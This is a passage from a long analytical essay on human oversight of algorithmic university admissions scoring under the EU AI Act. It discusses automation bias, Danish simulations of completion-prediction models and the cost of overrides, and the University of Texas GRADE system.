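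The right to an explanation could be an exception to the postponement. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the right's starting date as 2 August 2026, since the amendment postponed only parts of Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the rule that makes admissions tools high-risk is in Chapter III and doesn't apply until December 2027. A university could therefore argue that it has no high-risk system to explain yet, and the amendment doesn't settle whether it would be right.

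### The fines

Providers that breach their duties, including those under Articles 13 and 14, can be fined up to €15 million, as can deployers that breach their duties under Article 26. For a company, the limit is 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, so a small vendor with a turnover of €2 million would face a fine of at most €60,000.

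A public university may face no fine, because Article 99(8) lets each member state decide how far authorities can fine public bodies. The EU-wide list of finable breaches also omits failure to carry out the impact assessment and violations of the right to an explanation. Member states must still set penalties or other enforcement measures for any infringement of the Act, and these may include warnings and non-monetary measures. National law therefore determines what a public university risks by skipping the assessment.

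One factor in setting a fine favours real oversight, because authorities are to consider how responsible the organisation was, given the technical and organisational measures it had taken. A university that can show it trained its overseers and acted on their warnings should fare better than one with only a signed policy. But for many state universities, an order to suspend a tool in February may be a bigger threat than a fine.

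### What the Act leaves open

The Act sets no minimum reading time, no share of files that staff must read, no rate at which overseers must detect errors and no number of overseers. Article 26(3) leaves the university free to organise its own resources when it implements the provider's measures. The Act therefore has no figure for judging whether two trained officers are enough to oversee 10,000 scores.

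Article 14(5) sets a fixed procedure for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The rule has exceptions for policing and border control, and there is no equivalent for admissions. Since the legislators spelled out a two-person check where they wanted one, a court is unlikely to read one into the general wording of Article 14.

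Defenders can reply that fixed numbers would make poor rules. An officer can meet a minimum reading time by leaving a file open without reading it. A required number of detected errors would be harder to meet with an accurate tool, because there would be fewer errors to find. A required share of files could make staff spend time on clear cases instead of those near the cut-off. A general standard can also require more of a national agency with 200,000 applicants than of a small college. This seems right, but a university still needs to know what the standard requires before it can plan its staffing.

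National law could supply some of the detail. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* treats the impact assessment as a minimum, so member states may demand more rigorous scrutiny before deployment, whereas providers' duties are the same across the EU. Article 26 also allows other national duties on deployers. A member state could perhaps require its universities to read every file before rejecting anyone, but would have much less freedom to make vendors add a feature to their software.

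The European Commission is supposed to supply most of the rest. According to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a repost of a Commission notice, it planned to develop guidelines on the high-risk requirements and on providers' and deployers' duties during 2026. Neither set seems to have appeared by early December. The Commission adopted guidelines on transparency in 2026, but its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* page concerns Article 50, which covers matters such as telling people that they are talking to a machine.

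The 2026 amendment added Article 26 to the subjects on which the Commission must issue guidelines, so the Commission will have to address what competence and support mean for a deployer. The European Union set no deadline for these guidelines and asked only, in the preamble, that supporting measures be ready "in due time". By contrast, it set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for separate guidelines on how the Act fits with product safety law. Some national authorities have already published their own guidance. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, devoted its *Human oversight guideline* to Article 14, but the guideline can't settle how authorities in other member states will interpret that article.

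## The case that the duty leaves oversight nominal

Critics of the oversight duty expect universities to comply with it on paper while still deciding almost every application by score. Most argue that people can't oversee the scores as the law requires, or that nobody could tell whether they had. A few object to any use of predictions to decide about people, even under human oversight.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

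*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) sorts 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official texts from around the world by the role they give people. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that staff may depart from the algorithm. The other seven, including the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, call for "meaningful" human input.

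Green thinks all three approaches fail. An organisation can get around a rule about solely automated decisions by having somebody sign them. Discretion doesn't help much, because people are bad at telling good outputs from bad ones. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. But police in Detroit arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. Green's complaint is that people both follow and overrule the algorithm in the wrong cases, so more freedom to overrule it can add errors.

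Under the texts that call for meaningful input, overseers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it, and weigh all the evidence instead of depending on its output. Article 14 contains close versions of all three conditions. Green replies that the judges already had the authority to disagree, that explanations can make people trust an algorithm more even when it is wrong, and that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. An agency that adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff also then asks the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own.

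That irony has less force in admissions than it seems to. An officer has to notice the cases where the model can't account for something she can see, such as a misread grading scale or a letter explaining a year of illness, but she doesn't have to out-predict it across 10,000 applicants. Green grants that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. He also reports that people can do better if they make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion.

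Most of Green's evidence comes from courts, policing and laboratory tasks, and it may not carry over to admissions. At the university that Lee and colleagues studied, showing officers a higher score for the same applicant made little difference to the chance of admission. Still, Green's review makes it unreasonable for a university to assume, without checking, that its overseers catch errors.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on the roles people play in running AI systems, offers another reply. It points out that Article 14 requires "effective" oversight, which a person's mere presence doesn't satisfy. Article 14 could therefore protect people better than the GDPR rule, even though the overseer needn't take part in every decision. But the paper concedes that it is hard to set a threshold for effectiveness when nobody has defined what is safe enough. The overseer's power to intervene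 also does little for an applicant whose file nobody opened.

### A false sense of security

Green also argues that oversight rules make flawed tools acceptable. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the state's highest court considered COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court let judges use it in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because a score can improve sentencing only if it is allowed to change some sentences.

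Universities that call a score "one factor among many" can't consistently claim that it both improves their choices and affects nobody's chances. They can, however, let the score affect the outcome only in close cases.

After the Detroit arrest, the companies behind the facial recognition system blamed the people operating it, and the police disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the police chief had said that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green thinks the people who chose the tool were more responsible than the people who used it. Even perfect overseers wouldn't solve this, since better quality control makes it harder to argue that an agency should never have adopted the tool. Green wants agencies to justify a tool publicly before they adopt it.

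The final Act has a better answer to this than the Wisconsin court had. It also regulates training data, accuracy, record-keeping and technical documentation, and its fines fall on providers and deployers rather than on the officer who approved a wrong score. But these provisions don't fully answer Green. The Act sets no minimum accuracy for an admissions score, vendors assess their own tools, and a university can still discipline an officer for missing an error she had three minutes to find.

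### Professionals as supervisors of software

Colonna reaches a similar conclusion from education law. On her reading, the Act makes the university formally responsible, but its teachers and administrators have to do the oversight. She doubts that many of them will have the training or the time. When the software treats someone unfairly, she expects them to absorb the blame, as a car's "crumple zone" absorbs the force of a crash.

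AI rules also treat a teacher as a check on a system, while education rules treat her as an autonomous professional. For the latter, Colonna cites the protection of academic freedom in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and a 1997 UNESCO recommendation on university teachers. Colonna gives the example of grading software that staff check periodically for bias. These checks may satisfy the AI rules even if nobody has used professional judgement on a particular student's work, in which case oversight is a formality. An admissions office could similarly compare offer rates between groups every month without opening any low-ranked files.

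Vendors have a lot of influence over oversight because they choose many of the measures for it. Their engineers may decide what a professor selecting doctoral students sees first and how easily she can reopen a rejected file. Colonna objects that this lets private companies determine what legal principles mean in practice. She also expects teachers who oversee the software to gradually start assessing students the way it does. If that happened in admissions, officers would get worse at noticing the score's mistakes.

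Colonna warns that checking automated grades properly could take as long as grading by hand, and that teachers would no longer learn about their students by reading their work. In admissions, rereading every file would likewise use up all the time the score saved, though reading a sample would take less time. The concern about learning applies less to admissions, because an admissions officer will never teach most of the applicants.

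Much of Colonna's paper is about teaching and grading, and she is predicting how oversight will work under duties that don't apply yet. Defenders can reply that Article 26 requires the support she fears staff will lack. A university can also decline a tool if supervising it properly costs too much, and Colonna wants institutions to ask whether they should adopt a tool at all. But universities usually buy scoring tools because they are short of readers, so they will be tempted to underestimate how many staff oversight needs.

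### Can a law require awareness?

The Act's mention of automation bias shows that legislators knew about the problem, and it seems to respond to critics such as Green. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write that Article 14 is, to their knowledge, the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt that it will be easy to enforce. It requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias, and awareness is a state of mind, which is hard to verify.

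Courts routinely judge states of mind, for instance when they decide whether a defendant acted with intent. A more practical worry is that vendors will add a paragraph on automation bias to the manual and consider the duty met. Laux and Ruschemeier reject the view that this is enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective and a warning may have no effect. They think providers must take measures to make the bias less likely. If the bias occurs anyway, that could be evidence that somebody failed in their duty.

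Someone then has to prove that it occurred. A single decision will rarely prove it, because an officer who accepted a wrong score may have read the file and reached the same conclusion. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers were told and the time stamps on their decisions. A university would struggle, for example, to explain a log showing that one officer confirmed sixty rejections in ten minutes.

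Proof also depends on knowing what the right decision was. In an example from Laux and Ruschemeier, a vendor considers its hiring tool fair if the selection rate for women is at least 80 percent of the rate for men. A company invites three of ten women and four of ten men, so the ratio is 75 percent and the tool fails the vendor's test. But the overseer has to apply EU discrimination law, and courts applying that law have relied more on context than on statistics. The vendor, the company and a court could all disagree about whether there was anything to correct.

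Admissions has this problem too, but only for some kinds of error. Nobody can prove that one good applicant deserved a place more than another, but a grade read on the wrong scale is a clear mistake. Even without an agreed right answer, researchers can measure how far reviewers defer to a score. Lee and colleagues did this by showing officers scores from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random.

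*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the awareness duty into questions that an inspector could ask: whether the system shows several alternatives instead of a single prediction, whether more than one person oversees each case, and whether overseers know what over-reliance could do to the people affected. A university could answer yes to all of these and still not know whether its measures worked.

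*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, that Article 14 anticipates automation bias but cannot prevent it. It cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI assistance. That figure doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because it is a share of errors and doesn't show whether the clinicians made more mistakes with AI than without it.

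Laux and Ruschemeier want the EU's harmonised standards to refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that providers have to keep up with it. The obvious place for this reference is EN 18229-1, a forthcoming standard that should turn the oversight duty into engineering and governance measures, according to VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026). A standard could then require specific measures that research supports, which would be much easier to inspect than overseers' awareness of the bias.

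### Vendor or university?

The awareness duty in Article 14 falls on the provider, but the provider controls only some of the causes of automation bias. Research links the bias to tiredness, workload, training and accountability as well as to the design of the screen. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore read Article 14 together with the university's duties in Article 26, which would require a university to act against the bias wherever it controls the causes. They call this reading plausible, but Article 26 doesn't mention the bias.

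Until a court or the Commission settles the matter, the vendor can blame the university's three-minute reviews, and the university can blame the vendor's interface. Where a member state exempts public universities from fines, the university could have the least to lose if its officers approve scores without thinking, even though it sets their workload.

Because the Act names only automation bias, vendors also have a reason to encourage too much distrust. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that people sometimes show algorithm aversion, rejecting an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than a person's. They suggest the omission may be a choice to protect human autonomy while accepting some human error. In admissions, that error might harm an applicant whose high score was accurate.

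Data protection law could cover some cases the AI Act misses. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision where the lender's final decision was decisively based on it, even though a person at the lender had the power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier infer that an organisation can comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. A rejected applicant who could show that low scores nearly always led to rejection could therefore argue that the decision was automated without having to prove what any reviewer was thinking. The reviewer's formal power to decide wouldn't be a complete defence, though Article 22 has exceptions and the applicant would need the university's data.

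### An objection to prediction itself

The objection in *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) would apply even if the overseers were good. The paper uses the term "predictive optimization" for systems that predict a person's future with machine learning so that an organisation can make decisions about that person, and illustrates it with college admissions. The term covers models that predict applicants' first-year grades or whether they will complete their course. It excludes fixed rules about test scores, which involve no machine learning, and models that imitate admissions officers' past decisions, though Wang and colleagues warn that these models inherit every weakness of human judgement except inconsistency.

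"Against Predictive Optimization" reviews 387 reports, articles and web pages, identifies 47 possible examples of algorithms used to make decisions about people by predicting their futures, and studies eight closely. It finds seven recurring flaws and argues that technical fixes can't remove them. The table applies the flaws to a completion score and considers what an officer who reviews individual files could do about each.

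| Flaw | In a completion score | Could the officer correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Good predictions may not lead to good decisions | An applicant likely to drop out might finish with a grant or tutoring | Rarely, unless she can also offer support |
| The measured outcome differs from the real goal | Finishing a degree stands in for making good use of a place | Partly, by weighing other goals |
| The training data don't match the people scored | The university knows outcomes only for students it admitted | Partly, by spotting unfamiliar backgrounds |
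| Social outcomes are hard to predict | Illness, money and family affect who finishes | No, she can't foresee them either |
| Errors fall unevenly on groups | If completion rates differ, a calibrated score can't give both groups equal false-positive rates | No, this is a choice of policy |
| Proper appeals cost time | Applicants need explanations and someone to review their cases | Yes, but the review uses up the time saved |
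| People adapt to the measure | Applicants choose easier courses to raise their averages | Partly, if she knows the courses |

Several of these flaws arise before any officer opens a file, so Wang and colleagues don't expect supervision to fix the method. Documented accuracy may not be reliable either. Epic, an American health technology company, claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction tool, but a later study found 0.63. AUC measures how well a model separates cases from non-cases, with 0.5 equal to guessing and 1 perfect. A completion score could lose accuracy in the same way when a vendor sells it to a university whose students differ from those in the data used to develop it.

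The evidence about education is thinner. None of the eight systems is an admissions tool. The closest is Navigate, which predicts which enrolled students will drop out so that the university can offer help. For five of the seven flaws, Wang and colleagues relied on closely related tools or on their own analysis instead of direct evidence about Navigate. The consequences of a mistake also differ, because a wrong prediction from Navigate might bring a student tutoring she didn't need, while one in admissions could deny her a place.

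Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to justify such systems, and on their project page they call the systems "illegitimate by default" until developers do so. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they make only the milder claim that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms". The AI Act doesn't go as far as either, because it doesn't require a vendor to show that predicting completion is better than choosing students in some other way.

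Wang and colleagues accept that the case against prediction varies with how it is used. They count a place in graduate school as an opportunity, which needs less justification than a burden such as pretrial detention. Applicants who can try several universities with different criteria also have more protection than those who depend on one national agency.

They don't treat the unaided committee as a model either. They write that human judgement is noisy, costly, biased and arbitrary. One of their alternatives is a partial lottery, in which the university draws at random among applicants who meet a minimum standard. If 6,000 of 10,000 applicants met it and there were 1,000 places, five in six of the qualified would lose the draw, including some whom any careful reader would have chosen. A university that finds this unacceptable still has to compare applicants, and removing the score would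 leave it with its readers' inconsistencies and prejudices.

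## The case for letting scores rank applicants despite less oversight

The inconsistency of human readers can also support letting scores rank applicants with less oversight. If a model is better than a committee at predicting who will finish a degree, a committee that often overrules it will probably admit more students who drop out. A government can then ask whether the benefits of human oversight justify the additional dropouts.

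*Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy* (Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) uses Danish national student records to compare machine-learning rankings of applicants with the rankings that institutions actually used. It concludes that even a simple model would produce more graduates, but "at the cost of reduced human oversight and lower transparency". The extra graduates are a simulation result, while the loss of oversight is inferred, since nobody in the study reviewed or overrode a score. The paper was first released in 2024 and revised in April 2025, and it does not seem to have appeared in a journal.

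### Two routes to a place

Danish applicants apply to a programme, which means one subject at one institution, such as economics at the University of Copenhagen. They list up to eight programmes in order of preference. A central system then offers each applicant the highest programme on her list where she ranks high enough to get a seat.

Every applicant competes on the grade route, where rank depends only on the high-school grade average. Applicants can also opt into a staff route, where programme staff, typically academics, rank them. Each programme chooses its own criteria, such as work experience, essays or an entrance test, and must announce them at least a year ahead. Doing badly on the staff route doesn't hurt an applicant on the grade route.

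In 2017, 81 percent of the students in the data were admitted through the grade route and 19 percent through the staff route. The staff-route students had lower grades, averaging 5.8 against 7.6 on a scale with a top grade of 12. Yet 74 percent of them finished, compared with 67 percent of grade-route students.

Denmark's grade route already works without anyone judging individual cases. A computer sorts applicants by grade average, and the seats go to those at the top. If Denmark used a model instead, it would be replacing one formula with another.

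### Predicting who will finish

Nielsen and colleagues trained their models on 376,802 students from 2006 to 2016 and tested them on 47,404 students from 2017. This imitates real use, in which a model learns from past students and then ranks new ones. The models predicted whether students would complete the programme that had admitted them. The researchers chose this outcome partly because Danish universities' funding depends on completion. They also argue that Danish students have less reason than most to drop out voluntarily, because they pay no tuition and generally receive state support. They accept that some students gain from a programme they never finish.

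The main models used grades from lower secondary and high school, details of the courses, and the programme the student entered. They left out sex, origin and family background, as well as the essays and CVs that staff could read. So the comparison on the grade route is between a plain average and models that use much the same grades in more detail.

Nielsen and colleagues compared rankings using AUC, which here is the probability that a ranking puts a randomly chosen finisher above a randomly chosen non-finisher.

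The grade average and programme together reached at most 64.6 percent. With the fuller set of grades, logistic regression reached 68.5 percent, as did gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, reached 69.6 percent after training on each student's grades in chronological order. An LSTM, an older type of sequence network, reached 67.4 percent.

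These figures are modest, since even the transformer would put the wrong student first in about three pairs out of ten. More personal data hardly helped. No model exceeded 70.5 percent, even with parents' income, staff rankings or the applicant's other programme choices. This fits Wang and colleagues' view that social outcomes are hard to predict, but a ranking that predicts poorly can still be better than the one it replaces.

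### Turning away one student in ten

In 2023, Danish political parties agreed to shrink university intake. The cut is 10 percent in 2025–2029 compared with 2018–2022, according to the universities' association, Danske Universiteter (2026). Nielsen and colleagues simulated a similar cut on the students of 2017 by removing the lowest-ranked tenth in each programme, first by the existing rankings and then by each model's. All these students had been admitted, so the records show which of them finished.

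The cut removed 4,025 students, 3,470 from the grade route and 555 from the staff route.

| Ranking used for the cut | Students turned away who would have finished | Share of those turned away | Extra graduates compared with current rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current (grade average or staff) | 2,281 | 56.7% | – |
| Logistic regression | 1,904 | 47.3% | 377 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 1,890 | 47.0% | 391 |
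| LSTM | 1,863 | 46.3% | 418 |
| Transformer | 1,768 | 43.9% | 513 |

Logistic regression would have kept 377 more future graduates than the current rankings, but it would still have turned away 1,904 students who went on to graduate. The limited number of places doesn't explain these rejections, because about a third of all the students dropped out and the cut removed only about a tenth. A perfect ranking would have turned away almost no future graduates.

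At the average completion rates of the two routes, a lottery would have turned away roughly 2,700 future graduates. That is about 450 more than under the current rankings and about 830 more than under logistic regression.

The 1,904 are a difficult group for the person overseeing such a model. Nearly half of the model's rejections would be wrong in the sense that the student would have finished, but nothing identifies those students at the time. An officer who reversed rejections at random would bring back slightly more dropouts than graduates, so to do better she would need information that the model lacks.

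The simulated cut was also broader than the real one. Denmark's agreement covers academic bachelor's places at universities, and the University of Southern Denmark (SDU) has to cut 367 of them. The simulation covers all higher education, with health and welfare as the largest field. The 377 extra graduates are therefore not a forecast of what Denmark would gain by using a model to make its actual cut.

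### What the extra graduates are worth

Nielsen and colleagues value each extra graduate at about 230,000 dollars in tax revenue. They use the lowest figure from a Danish estimate of what higher education is worth compared with having none, which is 2.4 million kroner in 2007 prices. The state would collect about 1.4 million of that, or 1.6 million in 2016 prices, through income tax at 37.7 percent and consumption tax at 23 percent. For 377 extra graduates, the total is roughly 86 million dollars for each year's intake.

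Using the lowest return lowers the estimate, but other steps raise it. The estimate applies consumption tax to the whole 2.4 million, including the part already paid in income tax. A bigger problem is that the models predict completion of one programme, while the financial return comes from having any degree.

Gandil and Leuven (2022), in *College Admission as a Screening and Sorting Device*, studied Danish applicants close to the admission cut-offs. Among those who only just got into a programme on their grades, about 50 percent finished that programme, but 81 percent finished a programme of some kind. The simulation counts a student who leaves economics and later qualifies as a nurse as a dropout, and the revenue estimate treats her as someone with no higher education. Some of the students turned away would also find places elsewhere. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that they assume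 no effect on switching between programmes, but the 86 million estimate depends heavily on that assumption.

A place may also be worth more to some applicants than to others. Gandil and Leuven found that the staff route tended to admit people who did well in the programme but were more likely to struggle if they didn't get in. A completion score doesn't measure this benefit, so it would rank an applicant who would finish anywhere above one who would finish only here. Rambjer (2025) makes a related point in *Prediction versus Discretion* about caseworkers who assign unemployed people to training and similar programmes. Even a perfect forecast of who is at risk may not produce the best assignment, because the people at highest risk are not necessarily those a programme helps most.

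### The price of an override

On the cost side, Nielsen and colleagues allow 1 million dollars to set up the system and 16.6 million a year to run it. Only 1 million of the annual cost is for operating the system. The other 15.6 million is the price they put on human oversight:

0.18 × 377 graduates × 230,000 dollars ≈ 15.6 million dollars

They assume that people would override 18 percent of the model's predictions and that the gain from using the model would disappear in those cases. The state would still keep about 70 million of the 86 million. On this reading, the estimate supports using scores with oversight at least as much as using them without it.

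The 18 percent comes from American bail hearings. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who saw an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant before trial. The figure is the share of cases in which judges overrode the recommendation, though Nielsen and colleagues describe it as the share of judges who override. The judges overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain.

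That difference matters because the whole Danish gain comes from the students at the bottom of the ranking. If admissions officers reversed rejections as often as the judges reversed detentions, the price would be about 47 million dollars by the same formula. Nobody knows how often they would, and Nielsen and colleagues call their figure "a very uncertain estimate".

The assumption about what an override achieves matters more than the percentage of cases overridden. Relative to current rankings, G is the number of extra graduates from following the model in every case, and H is the number if every case went the way the overrides go. If people override a share r of cases, the total gain is (1 − r)G + rH, so oversight reduces the gain by r(G − H) graduates. Nielsen and colleagues set H at zero, which means an override returns the case to the performance of the current system. On that assumption,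 oversight always loses r × G graduates, however good the reviewers are. If reviewers were better than the model in the cases they chose to override, H would be larger than G and oversight would produce more graduates.

The bail study gives reasons to expect both good and bad overrides. Angelova and colleagues found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent did no better than chance. If admissions officers' overrides were no better than a lottery, H would be about −450, and the price at an 18 percent override rate would roughly double to 34 million dollars. But the remaining 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and in similar cases, but seem to have made better use of information it didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and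 finances, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

Bail judges are an imperfect guide to admissions. Those in the study usually decided from a written report before a hearing that generally lasted under five minutes. They had one lawful aim, to release most defendants while keeping misconduct before trial low. Angelova and colleagues mention that college admissions can have several legitimate aims, which makes it harder to measure whether discretion improves decisions. An officer might admit an applicant who is less likely to finish because the region needs doctors or because she wants a more varied class. The Danish calculation would count her decision as a loss even if the university wanted her to make it.

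### How much human judgement would go

Of the 377 extra graduates, 341 come from the grade route, where a crude formula now decides and nobody judges individual cases. The other 36 come from the staff route. About 90 percent of the gain therefore comes from replacing the formula and has little to do with whether people or models judge better.

On the grade route, a model could bring more legal oversight than there is now. A plain sort by grade average most likely falls outside the AI Act, so nobody has to be able to override it. Nielsen and colleagues expect a machine-learning ranking to be high-risk, which would make Article 14 apply. But applicants would lose transparency. Gandil and Leuven report that the Danish grade cut-offs are public and make front-page news, so an applicant can compare her average with last year's. With a model, she would find it harder to tell which programmes she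 could get into. Nielsen and colleagues also worry that applicants would choose courses for their expected effect on the score.

The staff route is the real test of human judgement, and the evidence from it is mixed. Among the 555 students cut from it, 64.5 percent of those whom staff had ranked lowest would have finished, compared with 58 percent of those whom logistic regression ranked lowest. The model did better even though it had no access to essays or CVs. But the comparison leaves out the applicants whom staff had turned down, so it tests only how well staff ranked the people they let in. That is the right test for a 10 percent cut, but it is weaker evidence of their judgement as a whole.

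Nielsen and colleagues cite Gandil and Leuven as evidence that human screening in Denmark is less effective and leads to poorer outcomes, but the study only partly supports this. Gandil and Leuven found that marginal applicants admitted through the staff route were 2 percentage points more likely to complete their programme than those admitted through the grade route. Most of this advantage came from who applied, since the extra work of an essay or a test seems to put off less committed applicants. When they held the pool of applicants fixed, essays picked out future graduates better than the grade average did, but tests, interviews and CVs did not.

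Medical schools provide a more favourable case. *Interdependent Values in Matching Markets* (Friedrich, Hackmann and colleagues, 2024) found that among students who entered Danish medical programmes by the staff route, those the programme had ranked higher were less likely to drop out. In 2002 the programme at Odense added a knowledge test and a personal interview, and its dropout rate fell substantially compared with rival programmes. Some of the problem moved to Aarhus, Odense's closest competitor, where dropout rose among students who would have preferred Odense.

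This is evidence against the idea that human selection adds nothing, though the change at Odense may also have affected who applied. The programme there also collected new information about its applicants, whereas an officer who disagrees with a low score after looking at it and a list of grades has collected none. The Danish evidence supports careful staff assessment more than quick corrections of a model's ranking, and a university that used scores to save staff time would be tempted to keep only the corrections.

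### A simple model or a slightly better one

The choice of model also affects oversight. Nielsen and colleagues believe a university could use logistic regression in compliance with the AI Act because people can see how it reaches a prediction. They think it is unclear whether a transformer could comply. Their transformer has about 26 million parameters, and the available methods for explaining such models can give inconsistent results or fail to reflect how the model reached its output.

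Nielsen and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to using any machine-learning model at all. Logistic regression raised the AUC by 4.1 percentage points over a grade-average baseline, and the transformer added only another 1.1. In an earlier abstract, they emphasized the advantages of the advanced models more, but in the revised paper they call those advantages small.

Whether the transformer's gains over logistic regression are small depends on the measure. In the simulated cut, the transformer kept 136 more future graduates, 36 percent on top of the original 377. Nielsen and colleagues value this at 31 million dollars a year and suggest it could pay for a lot of extra compliance work. AUC averages over all pairs of students, while the cut depends only on who ends up at the bottom, so a small difference in AUC can accompany a large difference in the results of the cut.

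However, the 31 million doesn't exempt a provider from the Act's oversight duty, so it doesn't make the transformer lawful if nobody can oversee the model properly. Still, Article 14 doesn't require people to be able to follow a model's every step, and good evidence of how often its predictions come true might provide some of the understanding the article does require. That evidence would be less likely to satisfy rejected applicants, who have a right to an explanation under Article 86.

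Logistic regression is also less simple here than it sounds. The training data contained 1,173 study programmes and 2,234 high-school specialisations, so the model could have thousands of weights if each gets its own. The grade average and the individual course grades overlap, so a single weight may mean little by itself. Most of the weights don't apply to a given applicant, though, so an officer could still list what raised or lowered that applicant's score.

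Such a list could reveal problems that an officer can act on. The Danish logistic regression replaces missing grades with the median, so a student who never took physics may get credit for an average physics grade. The model also seems to add a fixed amount for each programme instead of weighting grades differently by programme. If so, it would rank two applicants in the same order for mathematics as for literature. A mathematics department would have good reason to object, and could ask for a different model before any applicant lost a place. Such a flaw would be harder to find in a transformer, although that model may be less likely to have this one.

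Interpretability is most useful for catching wrong data and unreasonable rules. It is much less useful for identifying the 1,904 future graduates at the bottom of the list, because an officer may understand exactly why an applicant scored 0.4 and still not know whether she will graduate.

### Fairness between groups

Nielsen and colleagues compared how well each ranking worked for men and women, for students of Danish and immigrant origin, and for students from richer and poorer families. They drew an ROC curve for each group, which plots the share of finishers admitted against the share of non-finishers admitted at each cut-off. They then measured the area between the curves of the two groups being compared. An area of zero means the ranking separates finishers from non-finishers equally well in both groups.

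By this measure, most of the models were about as fair as the current rankings, and the LSTM was somewhat fairer. A government that cared about this kind of fairness could choose the LSTM and give up some of the transformer's accuracy. The comparison weakens the common objection that scores have unequal accuracy, because the grade average and the staff rankings did too.

A ranking can be equally accurate for two groups and still reject far more people from one of them. The models' average scores and error rates differed between groups. These differences mostly worked against historically disadvantaged groups, though the differences by sex worked against men. In the tests, students with similar scores appeared to finish at similar rates regardless of group.

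Nielsen and colleagues couldn't run the same error-rate tests on the existing system because it produces ranks, not predicted probabilities. The study therefore doesn't show whether a model would increase or reduce these differences. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that a government could adjust the scores to make outcomes more equal, which would turn affirmative action into an explicit part of the formula. An officer reading files one at a time can't make that choice consistently, and probably shouldn't have to.

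### Applicants who are not in the data

All of these results concern people whom Danish institutions admitted. They suit decisions about which admitted students to leave out when places are cut, but choosing among all applicants is a different task. Nielsen and colleagues say they can't extend their results to that wider group, and they want further evaluation before anyone uses such a model. Even among admitted students, the models' advantage is clear only for cuts of up to about 20 percent, whereas a university that offers 1,000 places to 10,000 applicants turns away 90 percent.

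Denmark also has unusually good records, which cover the whole country and link each student's school grades to her later studies. A university elsewhere may have only records from its own former students, with transcripts in several formats. Nielsen and colleagues warn that other countries may not easily match these conditions.

The data include only students with Danish school grades on record. An applicant like Ana, whose excellent foreign marks the tool misread, would probably not be among them, so the Danish figures can't measure how much an officer would add by catching an error like hers. They estimate the downside of overrides using students with clean, complete records, for whom a human check has the least to correct.

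## Whether a person still decides when scores sort the applications

The Danish figures come from a simulation, so they can't show how much staff would still read once a model had sorted the files. The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used such a model, GRADE (Graduate Admissions Evaluator), to sort its PhD applications from 2013 until early 2020. Waters and Miikkulainen (2013) described how they built the system and how the admissions committee used it in its first full season.

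### How GRADE scored an applicant

In the early 1990s the department received about 200 PhD applications a year, and at least two reviewers read each file. In 2013 it received 588 applications but did not have many more professors to read them.

Waters and Miikkulainen trained GRADE on 1,467 applications from 2009 to 2012, each labelled with the committee's decision, so the score predicted admission, not completion of the doctorate. The model was a logistic regression with a penalty on the size of its weights, which set a weight to zero if its input added too little to the predictions. Only 58 of the 427 inputs kept a nonzero weight.

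GRADE's inputs included grades, test scores, the department's past admission rate for applicants from the same university, and a rating of that university as elite, good or other, based on a faculty survey. GRADE also used the wording of recommendation letters, in which words such as "best" and "research" predicted admission, while "good" and "programming" predicted rejection. It had no information on publications, awards, undergraduate subject or who had written the letters, because the developers couldn't extract these reliably. They left out the statement of purpose because its text hadn't improved the predictions.

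GRADE showed reviewers a score from 0 to 5 and a comment naming the applicant's two strongest and two weakest attributes. To measure the effect of an attribute such as recommendation letters, it replaced the applicant's letters with those of every other applicant in turn and averaged the resulting probabilities of admission. If she had a 30 percent chance of admission with her own letters and an average of 20 percent with other people's, her letters raised her chance by 10 percentage points.

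### Four minutes for most files

The score determined how much reading each file had to receive.

| GRADE score | Files in 2013 | Required reading |
|---|---|---|
| Above 4.4 | 27 | Check |
| Above 3.83, up to 4.4 | 148 | Full review |
| 3.83 or below | 413 | Check |

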